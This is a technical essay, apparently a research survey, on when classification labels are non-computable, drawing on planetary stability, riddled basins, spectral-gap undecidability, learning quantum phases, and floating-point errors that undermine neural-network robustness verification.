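Parker also applies decidability up to measure zero to an old question in astronomy, whether the planets will stay close to their present orbits forever. A theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser covers systems that differ only slightly from ones with an exact solution, such as a star with very light planets, which barely disturb each other. For most starting states, the motion is stable and remains forever on a torus, a doughnut-like surface that usually has more dimensions. The tori together fill a positive volume, but there are gaps between them everywhere, much as in the set with holes. Parker shows that the union of the tori is not decidable up to measure zero.

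Parker is more cautious about the solar system itself. He writes in the 2006 paper that its stability "may well be undecidable" in this sense, and in his doctoral thesis that the result "suggests that the stability problem is indeed undecidable". The caution is justified, because the theorem gives a set of known stable orbits, and a start in one of the gaps between them may also be stable. In typical systems with two degrees of freedom, a trajectory in a gap can't get past the tori on either side, so it stays close to them forever. All starts are then labelled "stable", although the union of the tori is still undecidable. With more planets, trajectories may get past the tori. Proving that stability is undecidable would require showing that unstable starts of positive measure lie arbitrarily close to many stable ones, which the theorem about tori doesn't establish.

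The question also concerns unlimited time, whereas astronomers usually study a finite period. Batygin and Laughlin, in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System*, simulated the Sun and eight planets over 20 billion years and found no severe instability. They then searched for possible unstable evolutions and found one in which Mercury falls into the Sun after about 1.26 billion years and another in which it collides with Venus after about 862 million years. Whether two planets collide within a fixed period is much closer to a threshold problem. An algorithm can confirm a clear collision or a clear miss, and fails only in borderline cases, such as when two planets just touch. The forecast still requires very precise data because the system is chaotic, but the starting states no longer all lie on the boundary.

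### Symmetry and noise

Sommerer accepts that riddled basins are much rarer than chaos because they depend on an ideal symmetry. His particle has them because motion along y = 0 never leaves that line, and even a slight asymmetry in the potential would generally make it leave. But he points out that symmetry is common in engineering. For example, two identical coupled oscillators that are exactly in step remain in step, so their synchronised states, like the line y = 0, form a surface that motion never leaves. James Heagy, Thomas Carroll and Louis Pecora at the US Naval Research Laboratory demonstrated riddled basins in an electronic circuit of this type.

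No two real circuits are identical, however, and all are noisy. Sommerer explains that noise keeps the particle from converging completely to its attractor. Starting points that lead to the other well are always close by, so noise eventually moves the particle onto one of them and it switches wells. It keeps switching, though the waits may be longer than any experiment. The noisy system therefore has no final state, and the exact classification problem exists only for the idealised equations. In practice, apparently identical trials end differently.

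Non-computable basins don't always need a symmetry. In *Robust Non-Computability of Dynamical Systems and Computability of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Graça and Zhong (2024) construct a smooth, computable system with a stable resting point whose basin is non-computable, and they describe this non-computability as robust. Riddling can't be the cause, because every start close enough to a stable resting point leads to it. An algorithm given a neighbourhood of such starts can confirm that another start belongs to the basin by simulating the system from there until it enters the neighbourhood. As with the halting programs, this method can't confirm the other label, that a start lies outside the basin.

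### Learning to predict the basin

A machine-learning model can learn the label directly from examples of starts and their final states, or it can learn the equation of motion and simulate new trajectories. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) takes the second approach with a reservoir computer, a recurrent neural network in which training adjusts only the output layer. The paper tests whether the model can predict motion in regions that its training data didn't cover. It uses simulated data from the Duffing system, which resembles a particle in two wells, and from a pendulum that comes to rest over one of several magnets. It labels each predicted trajectory by the resting point to which it converges and compares the resulting basins with the true ones. Earlier studies had found both systems challenging for typical reservoir computers. However, the systems' only attractors are resting points,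 as in Sommerer's first stage, so success on them is weak evidence about how the method would perform on riddled basins.

Other recent work predicts properties of basins instead of the label of each start. *Characterization of Fractal Basins Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) trains image-recognition networks to estimate a basin's fractal dimension from its picture. This can help researchers judge how unpredictable a system is, without the network having to classify any particular start correctly. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) follows basins as a system's parameters change, so researchers don't have to simulate a fine grid of starts for every setting. It assumes that boundaries generally move continuously under small parameter changes, except at certain critical values. When basins are intermingled, the boundary fills the whole space, so there is no curve to follow.

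The uncertainty exponent α roughly indicates how well a model could learn riddled labels directly. Suppose the model gives each new start the label of the nearest training example, and N examples are spread evenly over a two-dimensional region. The distance to the nearest example is typically proportional to N^(-1/2), so the error rate is proportional to N^(-α/2). Halving the error rate takes 4 times as many examples in the first stage, where α is 1, and about 5 times as many in the second, where α is 0.85. In the third stage, where α is about 0.01, it takes 2^200 times as many, or roughly 10^60. A neural network might do better by learning, for instance, that starts very close to one attractor usually lead to it. But it can't be right almost everywhere, because Parker's argument applies to every algorithm.

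The training labels would also be unreliable. Sommerer notes that each simulated trajectory follows a real one with a slightly different starting point. This is enough for estimating what fraction of starting points leads to each well, so his pictures are statistically sound. In a riddled basin, however, the slightly different starting point may have a different label, so the color of an individual point could be wrong.

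A model that learns the equation of motion needs far fewer examples, but it must estimate the parameters very accurately. If p is 0.1 instead of 0.098, small distances from the line y = 0 grow on average, roughly like e^(0.004t), and neither chaotic set is an attractor any more. A model with this 2 per cent error would predict that the particle switches between the wells forever and never reaches a final state.

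## Deciding whether a quantum material has an energy gap

The phase of a quantum material depends on its behaviour at unlimited size. This can make a label non-computable, just as unlimited time can for the final state of Sommerer's particle. The input describes how neighbouring atoms interact, and the label is whether the material has an energy gap.

### Ground states and spectral gaps

A quantum system such as a group of atoms in a crystal can have only certain energies. These energies are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the system's Hamiltonian. The ground state is the state with the lowest energy, which the system approaches as it cools towards absolute zero. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy and the next one.

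Suppose each of N atoms has two levels, with energies 0 and 1, and the atoms don't affect each other. The total energy can be 0, 1, 2, ..., N, so the gap is 1 however large N is. If the atoms interact, a disturbance can spread over many of them as a long wave. In some materials, waves take less and less energy as they get longer, so the possible energies just above the lowest one get closer together as the material grows. The XY model, in which neighbouring atoms interact through two of the three components of their spin, is a standard example.

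Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, define "gapped" and "gapless" for a square lattice of L × L atoms as L grows without limit. The material is gapped if, for some positive number γ, every large enough lattice has a single ground state and a gap of at least γ. It is gapless if the energies above the ground state fill a continuous range in the limit. The classification problem excludes the materials that fit neither definition.

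The labels matter because a gap affects how a material behaves at low temperature. In a gapped material, atoms far apart are almost independent, while gapless materials can have correlations over long distances. A change of phase at absolute zero also requires the gap to close, but the phases on either side can both be gapped. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in an external field, the ordered and disordered phases are both gapped, and only the point between them is gapless. In the families of materials below, one phase is gapped and the other is gapless, so determining the phase is equivalent to determining whether the material has a gap.

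### A Turing machine in the ground state

Cubitt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a material on an infinite square lattice is gapped. In their materials, every atom has the same finite number of levels, only neighbours interact, and the interactions are the same everywhere, so at most three finite matrices specify the whole lattice. For each whole number n, an algorithm can write down matrices for a material that is gapped if a fixed universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) halts on input n, and gapless if the machine runs forever.

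The matrix entries are exact algebraic numbers, so a classifier could read the complete input as a finite text. There are no borderline cases, because every gapped material has a gap of at least 1. The problem is therefore more like the halting labels on separated intervals than the threshold at 0.5.

A ground state doesn't change with time, so it seems an unlikely place to run a computation. Richard Feynman's idea was to put all the steps into one state. If ψ_t describes the machine after t steps, this history state is

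(|0⟩|ψ_0⟩ + |1⟩|ψ_1⟩ + ... + |T-1⟩|ψ_(T-1)⟩) / √T,

where the first part of each term is a clock. The interactions add energy whenever the machine's state at one clock time doesn't follow from its state at the previous one. Only a correct history avoids all these penalties, so it is the ground state and has energy 0. Daniel Gottesman and Sandy Irani showed that identical interactions between neighbours on a chain are enough to achieve this. Cubitt and colleagues then add a penalty for the machine's halting symbol, so that a history in which the machine halts has positive energy.

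The matrices carry the machine's input n, because all atoms follow the same rules and none can be singled out to hold it. They contain the complex number e^(iπφ), where the binary digits of φ are those of n. The machine in the ground state first recovers these digits with an algorithm called quantum phase estimation, then runs the universal machine on them.

The halting penalty is too weak by itself. It applies to only a small part of the history, and the resulting energy shrinks roughly as 1/T² when the history has T steps. As the chain and its history get longer, this energy tends to 0 whether or not the machine halts.

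Cubitt and colleagues solve this with a tiling by Raphael Robinson. His square tiles have marked edges and can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats but contains squares of sizes 4, 16, 64 and so on. Energy penalties for mismatched neighbours make this pattern the ground state of one layer of the material. A second layer holds a copy of the Turing machine along one edge of each square, and the size of the square limits the copy's tape and running time. If the machine halts, it halts in every square above a certain size, and each of these squares adds a small energy penalty. The number of such squares grows in proportion to the area of the lattice, so the total penalty grows without limit. Errors in the tiling could stop some copies from halting, but they would add more energy than they remove.

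If the machine runs forever, only the squares too small to hold the input contribute energy. An algorithm can calculate this contribution, and a constant term in the Hamiltonian offsets it, leaving the total energy slightly below 0.

The last step turns this difference in energy into a gap. Each atom gets one extra level. If every atom is in that level, the lattice has energy 0. If none are, the lattice contains the Turing machines and an ordinary gapless system such as the XY model, and its energy is the sum of theirs. If only some are, the energy is at least 1.

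- If the machine halts, the energy of the second arrangement grows without limit. The state with energy 0 is then the only one below 1, so the material is gapped.
- If the machine runs forever, the second arrangement has energies from just below 0 upwards, without any holes between them in the limit. The material is gapless.

Replacing the gapless system in this last step with a system that has a different property shows that this property is undecidable too, as long as a gapped material with independent atoms doesn't have it.

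Who first proved the result is in dispute. Seth Lloyd claims that his papers from 1993 and 1994 proved the spectral gap problem undecidable. Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf (2016) reply in *Comment on "On the uncomputability of the spectral gap"* by distinguishing the problem for arbitrary quantum Hamiltonians from the problem for many-body systems.

### One continuous parameter

Physicists usually draw a phase diagram by varying something continuous, such as a magnetic field. This doesn't work for the 2015 materials, because some of their matrix entries depend on the number of binary digits of φ. In binary, 0.5 has one digit after the point and 0.5 + 2^-100 has a hundred, so these entries jump even though φ barely changes. The construction also covers only numbers with finitely many binary digits, a set of measure zero.

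Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2019), in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams*, remove the dependence on the number of digits. In their materials, the interactions along the columns are fixed, and those along the rows are

a + β(a' + e^(iπφ) b + e^(-iπφ) b†),

where a, a' and b are fixed matrices, b† is the conjugate transpose of b, and β is a small fixed number. The real number φ is the only parameter, and the interactions change continuously with it.

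Phase estimation is no longer exact. The machine receives a superposition of digit strings, most of them close to φ, and the wrong strings add energy that could hide the effect of halting. Bausch and colleagues therefore use a different tiling, a grid of equal squares whose size can vary. Within each square, the tiles simulate a second, ordinary Turing machine that measures the square and marks its top edge. The mark's position determines an energy bonus that is large enough to offset the reading errors but too small to offset the penalty this construction gives to machines that have not halted. If the machine halts, squares of the right size have slightly negative energy, and a large lattice can contain as many of them as will fit. Halting therefore makes the material gapless, the reverse of the 2015 result.

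For every whole number η, the material with φ = 2^-η is gapless if the machine halts on input η and gapped if it runs forever. The label stays the same from 2^-η up to 2^-η + 2^(-η-ℓ), where ℓ is a whole number of at least 1. In binary, every φ in this interval has its first 1 in place η, followed by ℓ zeros, so the position of the first 1 gives the machine's input. For example, if η = 3 and ℓ = 1, the interval runs from 0.125 to 0.1875, and its numbers begin with 0.0010 in binary.

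This is worse than failure at a phase boundary. When the boundary is known, as with the threshold 0.5, a careful algorithm fails only on the boundary itself. Here the difficulty remains even if we know that φ lies in one of these intervals. Reading φ to within a hundredth is enough to recognise the interval for η = 3, since the neighbouring intervals end at 0.09375 and begin at 0.25. But to decide whether the material has a gap, we must still decide whether the machine halts on input 3, just as with the halting labels on a bounded domain.

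Bausch and colleagues conclude that there is a set of parameters with positive measure on which no algorithm can determine the phase, even if only computable numbers count as inputs. This is an advance because one could dismiss the earlier instances as exact values that no experiment would hit. However, an algorithm can still be wrong on only a small share of parameters, because a finite table can cover all but a tiny fraction of the intervals' total length, as with the halting labels. The theorem also sets ℓ = 1 only for machines that run forever. For a machine that halts, it guarantees some ℓ without limiting its size, so the gapless interval could be very short. Bausch and colleagues add that one can choose the machine so that both phases cover a substantial part of the diagram.

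These phase diagrams can have infinitely many transitions, which real ones rarely do. *Chaitin Phase Transition* (2024) shows that a phase diagram with only one transition can also be uncomputable, by constructing a family whose transition is at a well-defined but uncomputable point. The point encodes which programs halt, much like the earlier threshold h/2. Any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list determines only finitely many of the point's binary digits.

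### Infinite lattices and artificial materials

One objection is that every real sample is finite. The Hamiltonian of a finite lattice is a finite matrix, and an algorithm can approximate its two lowest eigenvalues. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the lattice grows, since the matrix for 25 two-level atoms already has more than 33 million rows, but it remains computable.

Cubitt and colleagues reply that physicists rarely calculate the gap of a full-sized sample, and instead simulate small lattices of increasing size and extrapolate. Extrapolation can fail without warning in the 2015 materials. Lattices may look gapless up to some enormous size and then have a gap of 1, because the squares are only then large enough for the machine to halt. No algorithm can calculate from the interactions how large a lattice has to be before extrapolation is safe. The theorem therefore rules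 out a general method of extrapolation, but the gap of a sample with a known number of atoms remains computable.

The materials are also very artificial. Cubitt and colleagues say that an estimate of the number of levels per atom would "certainly involve large exponentials", and Bausch and colleagues describe the interactions in their model as highly complex and specifically tailored. Neither group claims that any known material behaves this way. The 2015 theorem implies that some particular materials have a gap whose existence the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove, but the method can't identify them. The theorem also doesn't show that famous open questions about gaps are undecidable.

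Later work has removed some of the restrictions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result to chains of atoms, which physicists had regarded as much easier, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends it to materials with an additional symmetry. The main remaining restriction is on the number of levels per atom. Sergey Bravyi and David Gosset have completely solved the gap problem for chains of two-level atoms whose ground state minimises every interaction separately. Nobody knows how many levels are needed to make the problem undecidable.

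A more serious objection is that an arbitrarily small change to the one-dimensional materials makes their labels computable, as Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) prove in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*. A line has no tiling like Robinson's, so these materials use a special marker level that divides the chain into segments. Each marker raises the energy by 1/2, and each segment lowers it by slightly more than 1/2. The net reduction for a segment of w atoms is at most 2^(-2^w). If the machine halts, a segment just long enough for its run keeps this net reduction, and the reductions can add up over many such segments in a long chain. If the machine runs forever, a penalty outweighs the net reduction in every segment.

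Castilla-Castellano and Lucia increase the energy of each marker by a small amount ε. If ε is one millionth, a segment of five or more atoms now adds energy whatever the machine does, because the surplus for five atoms is at most 2^-32, about 2 × 10^-10. Only runs that fit into shorter segments can still affect the label, and an algorithm can check those by examining finitely many short chains. Reducing ε to 10^-30 raises the critical length only from five atoms to seven.

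This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the altered materials are different and some have different labels. For example, a material that was gapless because its machine halts after a long run becomes gapped. But it weakens the case for physical relevance, since nobody knows the interactions in a real material exactly. "Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension" predicted that small changes of this general kind would be harmless, because the penalties and bonuses it considered were much larger than the change.

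It is unclear whether the two-dimensional materials are equally fragile. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia point out that these materials rely on a rigid tiling rather than a single exact cancellation, and they don't expect a comparably simple change to disrupt the tiling. The labels of Bausch and colleagues stay the same under small changes in φ within each interval, but it is unknown whether they stay the same when the other matrix entries change.

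### Which of the two labels an algorithm can confirm

The theorems so far concern lattices with edges. A material can have a gap in its interior while disturbances at its edges take almost no energy, so the result can depend on how one treats the boundary. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) study an infinite material without edges in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*. Its bulk gap is the largest γ for which the material has some ground state where every local disturbance requires at least γ of energy, after adjusting for the size of the disturbance.

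The bulk gap is also undecidable. Xu and colleagues add more levels to the one-dimensional materials so that every ground state of the infinite chain is gapless if the machine halts, and some ground state has a gap of at least 4 if it runs forever.

However, an algorithm can approach the bulk gap from above. It takes a finite window of the infinite material and checks whether any consistent set of measurement averages for the atoms in the window is compatible with a gap of γ. If none is, the bulk gap is smaller than γ. Larger windows and more kinds of disturbance give tighter bounds, which converge to the true gap. If we know that the gap is either 0 or at least 1, the algorithm can confirm "gapless" as soon as a bound falls below 1. No algorithm can always confirm "gapped", because such an algorithm could be used to determine which machines run forever.

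With edges, the confirmable label depends on the construction, since an algorithm can only confirm that a machine halts.

| Materials | Lattice | Machine halts | Machine runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues | Square lattice with edges | Gapped | Gapless |
| *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* | Chain with ends | Gapless | Gapped |
| Bausch and colleagues | Square lattice with edges | Gapless | Gapped |
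| Xu and colleagues | Infinite chain without ends | Gapless | Gapped |

Together, the results in the first two rows rule out any general method for approaching the gap of a lattice with edges, whether from above or from below. The method of Xu and colleagues is still possible only because it concerns the bulk gap, which is a different quantity. They show that a family can have a positive bulk gap even if it is gapless with edges.

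Xu and colleagues also apply the method to the open question of whether the kagome antiferromagnet, a model of magnetic atoms in a pattern of triangles and hexagons, is gapped. Large simulations in 2011 indicated a gap, while later ones on infinitely long cylinders indicated none. With a window of 45 atoms, the method gives an upper bound of 0.94J on the bulk gap, where J is the strength of the interaction, compared with 4J/3 from the simplest earlier argument. The question remains open because the new bound is compatible with both a gap and no gap. The calculation also doesn't yet account for rounding errors in the software.

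### Classifiers that learn phases from data

Machine-learning models can still classify phases with a mathematical guarantee, because the theorems behind it use assumptions that exclude the undecidable cases or change the question.

*Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (Huang, Kueng and colleagues, 2021) is an influential early example. Its models take as input a "classical shadow" of a quantum state. To produce the shadow, experimenters prepare the state repeatedly, each time measuring every two-level atom along a direction chosen at random from three, and record the results. A modest number of repetitions is enough to estimate any property that involves only a few atoms at a time.

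Their first theorem concerns a model that trains on shadows for random parameter values and then predicts properties of the ground state for new values. The theorem assumes that the Hamiltonian changes smoothly with its parameters and that the gap stays above a fixed positive number throughout. Every training and test example is therefore gapped, so the model never has to determine whether a gap exists. The theorem bounds only the average error over parameter values, so the error at some values can be large. For a fixed average error, the amount of training data needed grows polynomially with the number of parameters, but the exponent increases as the permitted error decreases.

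The second theorem is about classification. If some function of small groups of atoms distinguishes the two phases, a model can learn to distinguish them from an amount of labelled data that grows polynomially with the size of the system. In the simplest case, a measurable quantity averages at least 1 in one phase and at most -1 in the other. Because of this margin, no example lies at the threshold between the classes.

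Huang and colleagues prove that no single measurable quantity separates two topological phases, which differ in their large-scale pattern of entanglement. A neural network trained to find such a quantity from raw measurements failed on a system of 200 two-level atoms. A method that used nonlinear functions of the shadows could tell the phases apart, as long as the random operations used to generate the examples hadn't scrambled them too much. Models can also succeed where the theorems don't apply. In a simulated chain of 51 atoms, a model trained on 20 parameter values from three phases predicted the ground state well, although the first theorem covers only a single phase.

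The second theorem does not cover the step from a finite sample to the infinite material, as the undecidable materials of Bausch and colleagues show. On an infinite lattice, each atom is certain to be in the extra level if the material is gapped and certain not to be if it is gapless. Measuring one atom therefore reveals the phase, and the assumption about small groups of atoms holds. But a classifier of this kind receives the state of a finite sample and not the interactions. If the sample is too small for the machine to halt, its ground state looks gapped even though the infinite material is gapless, so the classifier would answer "gapped", which is true only of the sample.

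*Estimating a Transition Point from Gibbs and Ground States* (Cai, 2026) studies how large a sample has to be to estimate the external field at which an infinite material changes phase. A learner can request cubes of any size at any field strength. In one example, each atom has levels A, B and C. Level C has an energy advantage of 0.01 per atom, but adds 1/16 for each exposed face on the surface. If all the atoms in a cube of side L switch to C, the energy falls by 0.01L³ and rises by 6L²/16, which is a net decrease only if L is greater than 37.5. The infinite material changes phase at a field of 0.49, but the ground states of all cubes up to side 37 change at 0.5. These ground states are exactly the same as if C had no advantage, so repeating the measurement on such cubes never reveals the difference.

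At low but non-zero temperatures, small cubes contain some of the missing information, but too little to be useful in practice. To find the transition to within 0.01 at the temperature Cai considers, a learner restricted to cubes of side 6 or less needs at least 0.8 × e^5200 samples in the worst case. If the learner can use cubes whose side is larger by a constant factor, the number of samples grows only with the square of the logarithm of the required precision.

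The necessary size has a known bound here. Cai assumes that there is exactly one transition and that a measurable average, the order parameter, is at most 1/4 on one side of it and at least 3/4 on the other. Cai also assumes that the field acts directly on this quantity. The slope of the energy per atom with respect to the field then changes by at least 1/2 at the transition. The energy per atom in a cube of side L differs from that of the infinite material by at most a known constant divided by L, so a large enough cube shows which side of the transition the field is on. In the undecidable materials, the energy per atom can differ by an arbitrarily small amount between the two phases, so no size computed in advance is enough. Under the same assumptions, Cai can also approximate the transition directly from the interaction matrices. Assuming exactly one transition would not be enough on its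 own, since *Chaitin Phase Transition* describes a material whose single transition is uncomputable.

Other recent guarantees use different assumptions. Cai notes that Rouzé, Stilck França and colleagues learn local properties of materials at positive temperature by assuming that correlations decay exponentially with distance. *Learning quantum Gibbs states locally and efficiently* (2025), by Chen, Anshu and Nguyen, uses local measurements within a larger material at positive temperature, so it doesn't need separately prepared small samples. Other work, including *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (2025) and *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026), covers phases that are hard to learn or recognise.

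No algorithm can check for every material whether the assumption of a constant gap holds, because that is the undecidable problem. For a particular family, physicists may be able to prove the assumption or support it with experiments. The upper bounds of Xu and colleagues can sometimes refute it by showing that the bulk gap is smaller than the guarantee requires.

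## Classifying digital images with a finite number of pixel values

Every non-computable problem discussed so far has infinitely many possible inputs, but a deployed image classifier has only finitely many. A camera turns the brightness at each point into one of a limited set of values, usually the whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the classifier receives only those numbers. Engineers call this quantization. Non-computability theorems about real-valued inputs therefore don't apply to any classifier in use. This doesn't settle whether the digital problem has the same answers as the original one, or whether a proof about real numbers holds for a network that rounds.

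### A table with every possible image

Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of integer vectors is computable. The proof uses a finite table, like the one for bounded domains whose classes lie a positive distance apart. If the vectors have d coordinates, all between -B and B for some whole number B, there are at most (2B + 1)^d of them. A program can store them all in a table with their correct labels and look up the input, because it can test integers for equality.

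The same proof covers numbers with a fixed number of decimal places, since multiplying by a power of 10 turns them into integers. It also covers 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual number format in machine learning, because 32 bits have only 2^32 combinations. The difficulty at a threshold disappears. If a pixel counts as "bright" from level 100 upwards, no input lies between 99, which is dark, and 100, which is bright.

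The table is far too large to build. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 grey levels for each of the 784 pixels, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

The proof also does not show how to find the labels. Suppose every image has label 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and label 2 if it is false. Either the program that always prints 1 or the program that always prints 2 computes this classifier, but nobody knows which. In a harder example, the 784 pixel values are the digits of a whole number n in base 256, and the image has label 1 if program n halts and label 2 if it runs forever. This classifier is also computable because it has finitely many inputs.

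For this second example, a short program can replace the table. Let K be the number of programs that halt among the first 256^784. Given K, a machine can run all of these programs in parallel until K of them have halted, and the rest will never halt. Storing K takes about 784 bytes, the same as a single image. So a program small enough for any computer correctly labels all 10^1888 images, but nobody knows K, and the program would take unimaginably long to run.

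Most classifiers of digital images cannot be computed by a program much shorter than a list of every image's label. If there are N possible images and two labels, the list takes N bits and there are 2^N possible classifiers. Fewer than 2^(N-20) programs are shorter than N - 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million classifiers has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list. Practical image classification is possible only because the labels people care about follow regularities that allow a much shorter program.

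### Images of every size

Undecidable problems reappear when the integer domain is unbounded, as with the halting labels on the whole numbers. Boche and colleagues acknowledge this but say that practical quantized problems typically don't have unbounded domains.

Non-computable classification problems can appear when one program has to accept inputs of any size, such as photographs of any resolution or texts of any length. If we read the pixels of an image of any size as the digits of n, a single program that labelled every image correctly would solve the halting problem. Fixing a maximum size makes the problem computable, but it doesn't help anyone find the labels.

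### When rounding changes the label

If the labels belong to the digital images themselves, as when people decide which digit each stored picture shows, the digital problem is the original problem. If the labels belong to a physical quantity, rounding can change them. For example, if a pressure of 100 units or more is "unsafe" and a sensor reports the nearest whole number, a pressure of 99.7 becomes 100 and is wrongly labelled unsafe. The same happens to all pressures between 99.5 and 100, which make up about 0.2 per cent of cases if all pressures from 0 to 255 are equally likely. A sensor with ten times finer steps reduces this share by a factor of 10.

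Finer steps help much less if the boundary between the labels is complicated. For Sommerer's particle with intermingled basins, the uncertainty exponent is about 0.01. Going from 8-bit to 16-bit readings makes the steps about 256 times finer but reduces the fraction of starting points whose label is uncertain by only about 5 per cent. In both cases a table of labels exists for the rounded starting points, but many of the labels would be wrong for the actual motion.

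Rounding is also a threshold problem. Exact rounding jumps at the midpoint between consecutive whole numbers, so no algorithm can compute it from approximations. A physical sensor avoids this problem by making a tolerant comparison, so for a brightness close to 99.5 it may output 99 one time and 100 another. Two photographs of the same scene can therefore have different pixel values and, if the classifier is sensitive to the difference, different labels.

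### A check on whether rounding preserves the value

In their 2024 preprint, Boche and colleagues claim that no algorithm can tell where rounding the input preserves the value of a non-computable function. Their Proposition 4.13 uses the function r(x) = ⌈x - 1/2⌉, which rounds x to the nearest whole number and rounds halves down. For a function f from real numbers to real numbers, the check at x is 1 if f(x) and f(r(x)) differ by less than a chosen number ε, and 0 otherwise. According to the proposition, if f is not computable on the computable numbers, then the check is not computable for any small enough positive ε.

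This is false as printed. Let f be the rounding function r, which is not computable because it jumps at 0.5. Rounding a whole number doesn't change it, so r(r(x)) = r(x) for every x. The check therefore always equals 1, and a program that always prints 1 computes it. The halting labels are another counterexample. If f(x) depends only on whether program r(x) halts, then rounding x never changes f(x), even though no algorithm computes f.

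Conversely, the check can be non-computable when f is computable. For example, if f(x) = x and ε = 0.1, the check is 1 when x is less than 0.1 from a whole number and 0 otherwise. This classifier on the real line takes both values, but every computable classifier on an interval is constant, so no algorithm computes it.

The same theorem gives a correct version of the proposition. The check equals 1 at x = 0, because r(0) = 0. It is therefore computable exactly when it equals 1 at every computable number, which means that rounding never changes the value of f by ε or more. This condition doesn't depend on whether f is computable. The conclusion of Proposition 4.13 holds for every computable function that isn't constant. If rounding never changed the value of such a function, the function would be constant on each stretch of numbers that round to the same whole number, and therefore constant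 everywhere, because it is continuous.

Boche and colleagues present the proposition as a direct consequence of an earlier one, which assumes that the approximating function is computable. Here the approximating function is f(r(x)), which is computable only if f has the same value at every whole number, because otherwise f(r(x)) jumps halfway between two whole numbers.

The 2025 journal version keeps the claim, as Proposition 4.12, and its derivation. It drops the preprint's heading "Non-Computability of the Quantization Function", but its introduction still describes the result as showing that this function is non-computable. Boche and colleagues restate the proposition as a theorem in their paper on the EU AI Act and conclude that quantization "itself exhibits Type 1 failure". Their theorem concerns the check, although the rounding function does exhibit this failure because it has jumps.

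For f(x) = x, rounding changes the value by the distance from x to the nearest whole number. This distance is computable, so a tolerant comparison can check whether it is below ε, and the answer is doubtful only when the distance is very close to ε. For some other functions, a tolerant comparison doesn't help. Let r(x) be x rounded to the nearest whole number, and suppose that f(x) is 1 if x is at least 1/8 away from every whole number and program r(x) halts, and 0 otherwise. For every program number n, rounding n + 1/4 preserves the value of f exactly when program n runs forever, so a reliable check at these points would solve the halting problem.

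### Networks verified over the real numbers

A network can be hard to check even when its domain is finite. A common safety requirement is robustness, which means that all images within some distance ε of a given image have the same label. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each pixel of an MNIST image may change by up to 0.1. Each pixel then has at least 26 permitted grey levels, so there are more than 10^1109 images to test. Verifiers are programs that try to prove robustness mathematically instead of testing each image, but their proofs usually apply to an idealised network that computes with real numbers.

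The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 therefore gives 0, but 2^24 - 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce different scores on different machines. Files in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, don't contain enough detail to determine the exact scores, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

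Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verifier had wrongly declared safe. They trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and used the verifier MIPVerify. They took 32 images from each collection and reduced the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image with a different label, ending with random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to the pixels. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers in the PyTorch software library. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The fastest but least accurate method accounted for 32 of the successes.

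These cases disprove the verifier's claims, but they don't show how often ordinary images are affected. Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, and the images' pixel values could lie between the usual 256 levels. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so some of the errors may come from the verifier instead of the network.

A later experiment removes the second uncertainty. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. It calculates a bound L on how fast the difference between the network's top score and any other score can change as the input changes. If every such difference is greater than L × ε, no input within distance ε can have a different label, provided that the network computes with real numbers.

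Murray found false guarantees for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, but only for ε between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. Two different 8-bit images, which have 256 levels per pixel, can't be that close, because they are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Murray then searched for false guarantees among pairs of 8-bit images at the much larger distances that researchers normally use, and found none for any of the three networks. The search was not exhaustive, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most guarantees hold by a much larger margin.

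### Networks built to exploit rounding

The result changes if an attacker can choose the network's weights. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then subtracted its effect from the output scores. Over the real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel. In floating-point arithmetic, the large intermediate numbers produce rounding errors about a million times bigger than before, and these errors remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the verifier still guaranteed robustness for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray made similar changes to the other two networks and repeated the search with 8-bit images.

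| Images | Distance ε | False guarantees found, original network | False guarantees found, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25 per cent) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5 per cent) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9 per cent) |

The percentages are shares of the guarantees the verifier issued. Both images in each pair have ordinary pixel values, so restricting the inputs to digital images doesn't remove the problem. The calculation that assigns labels to these discrete inputs still differs from the one in the proof.

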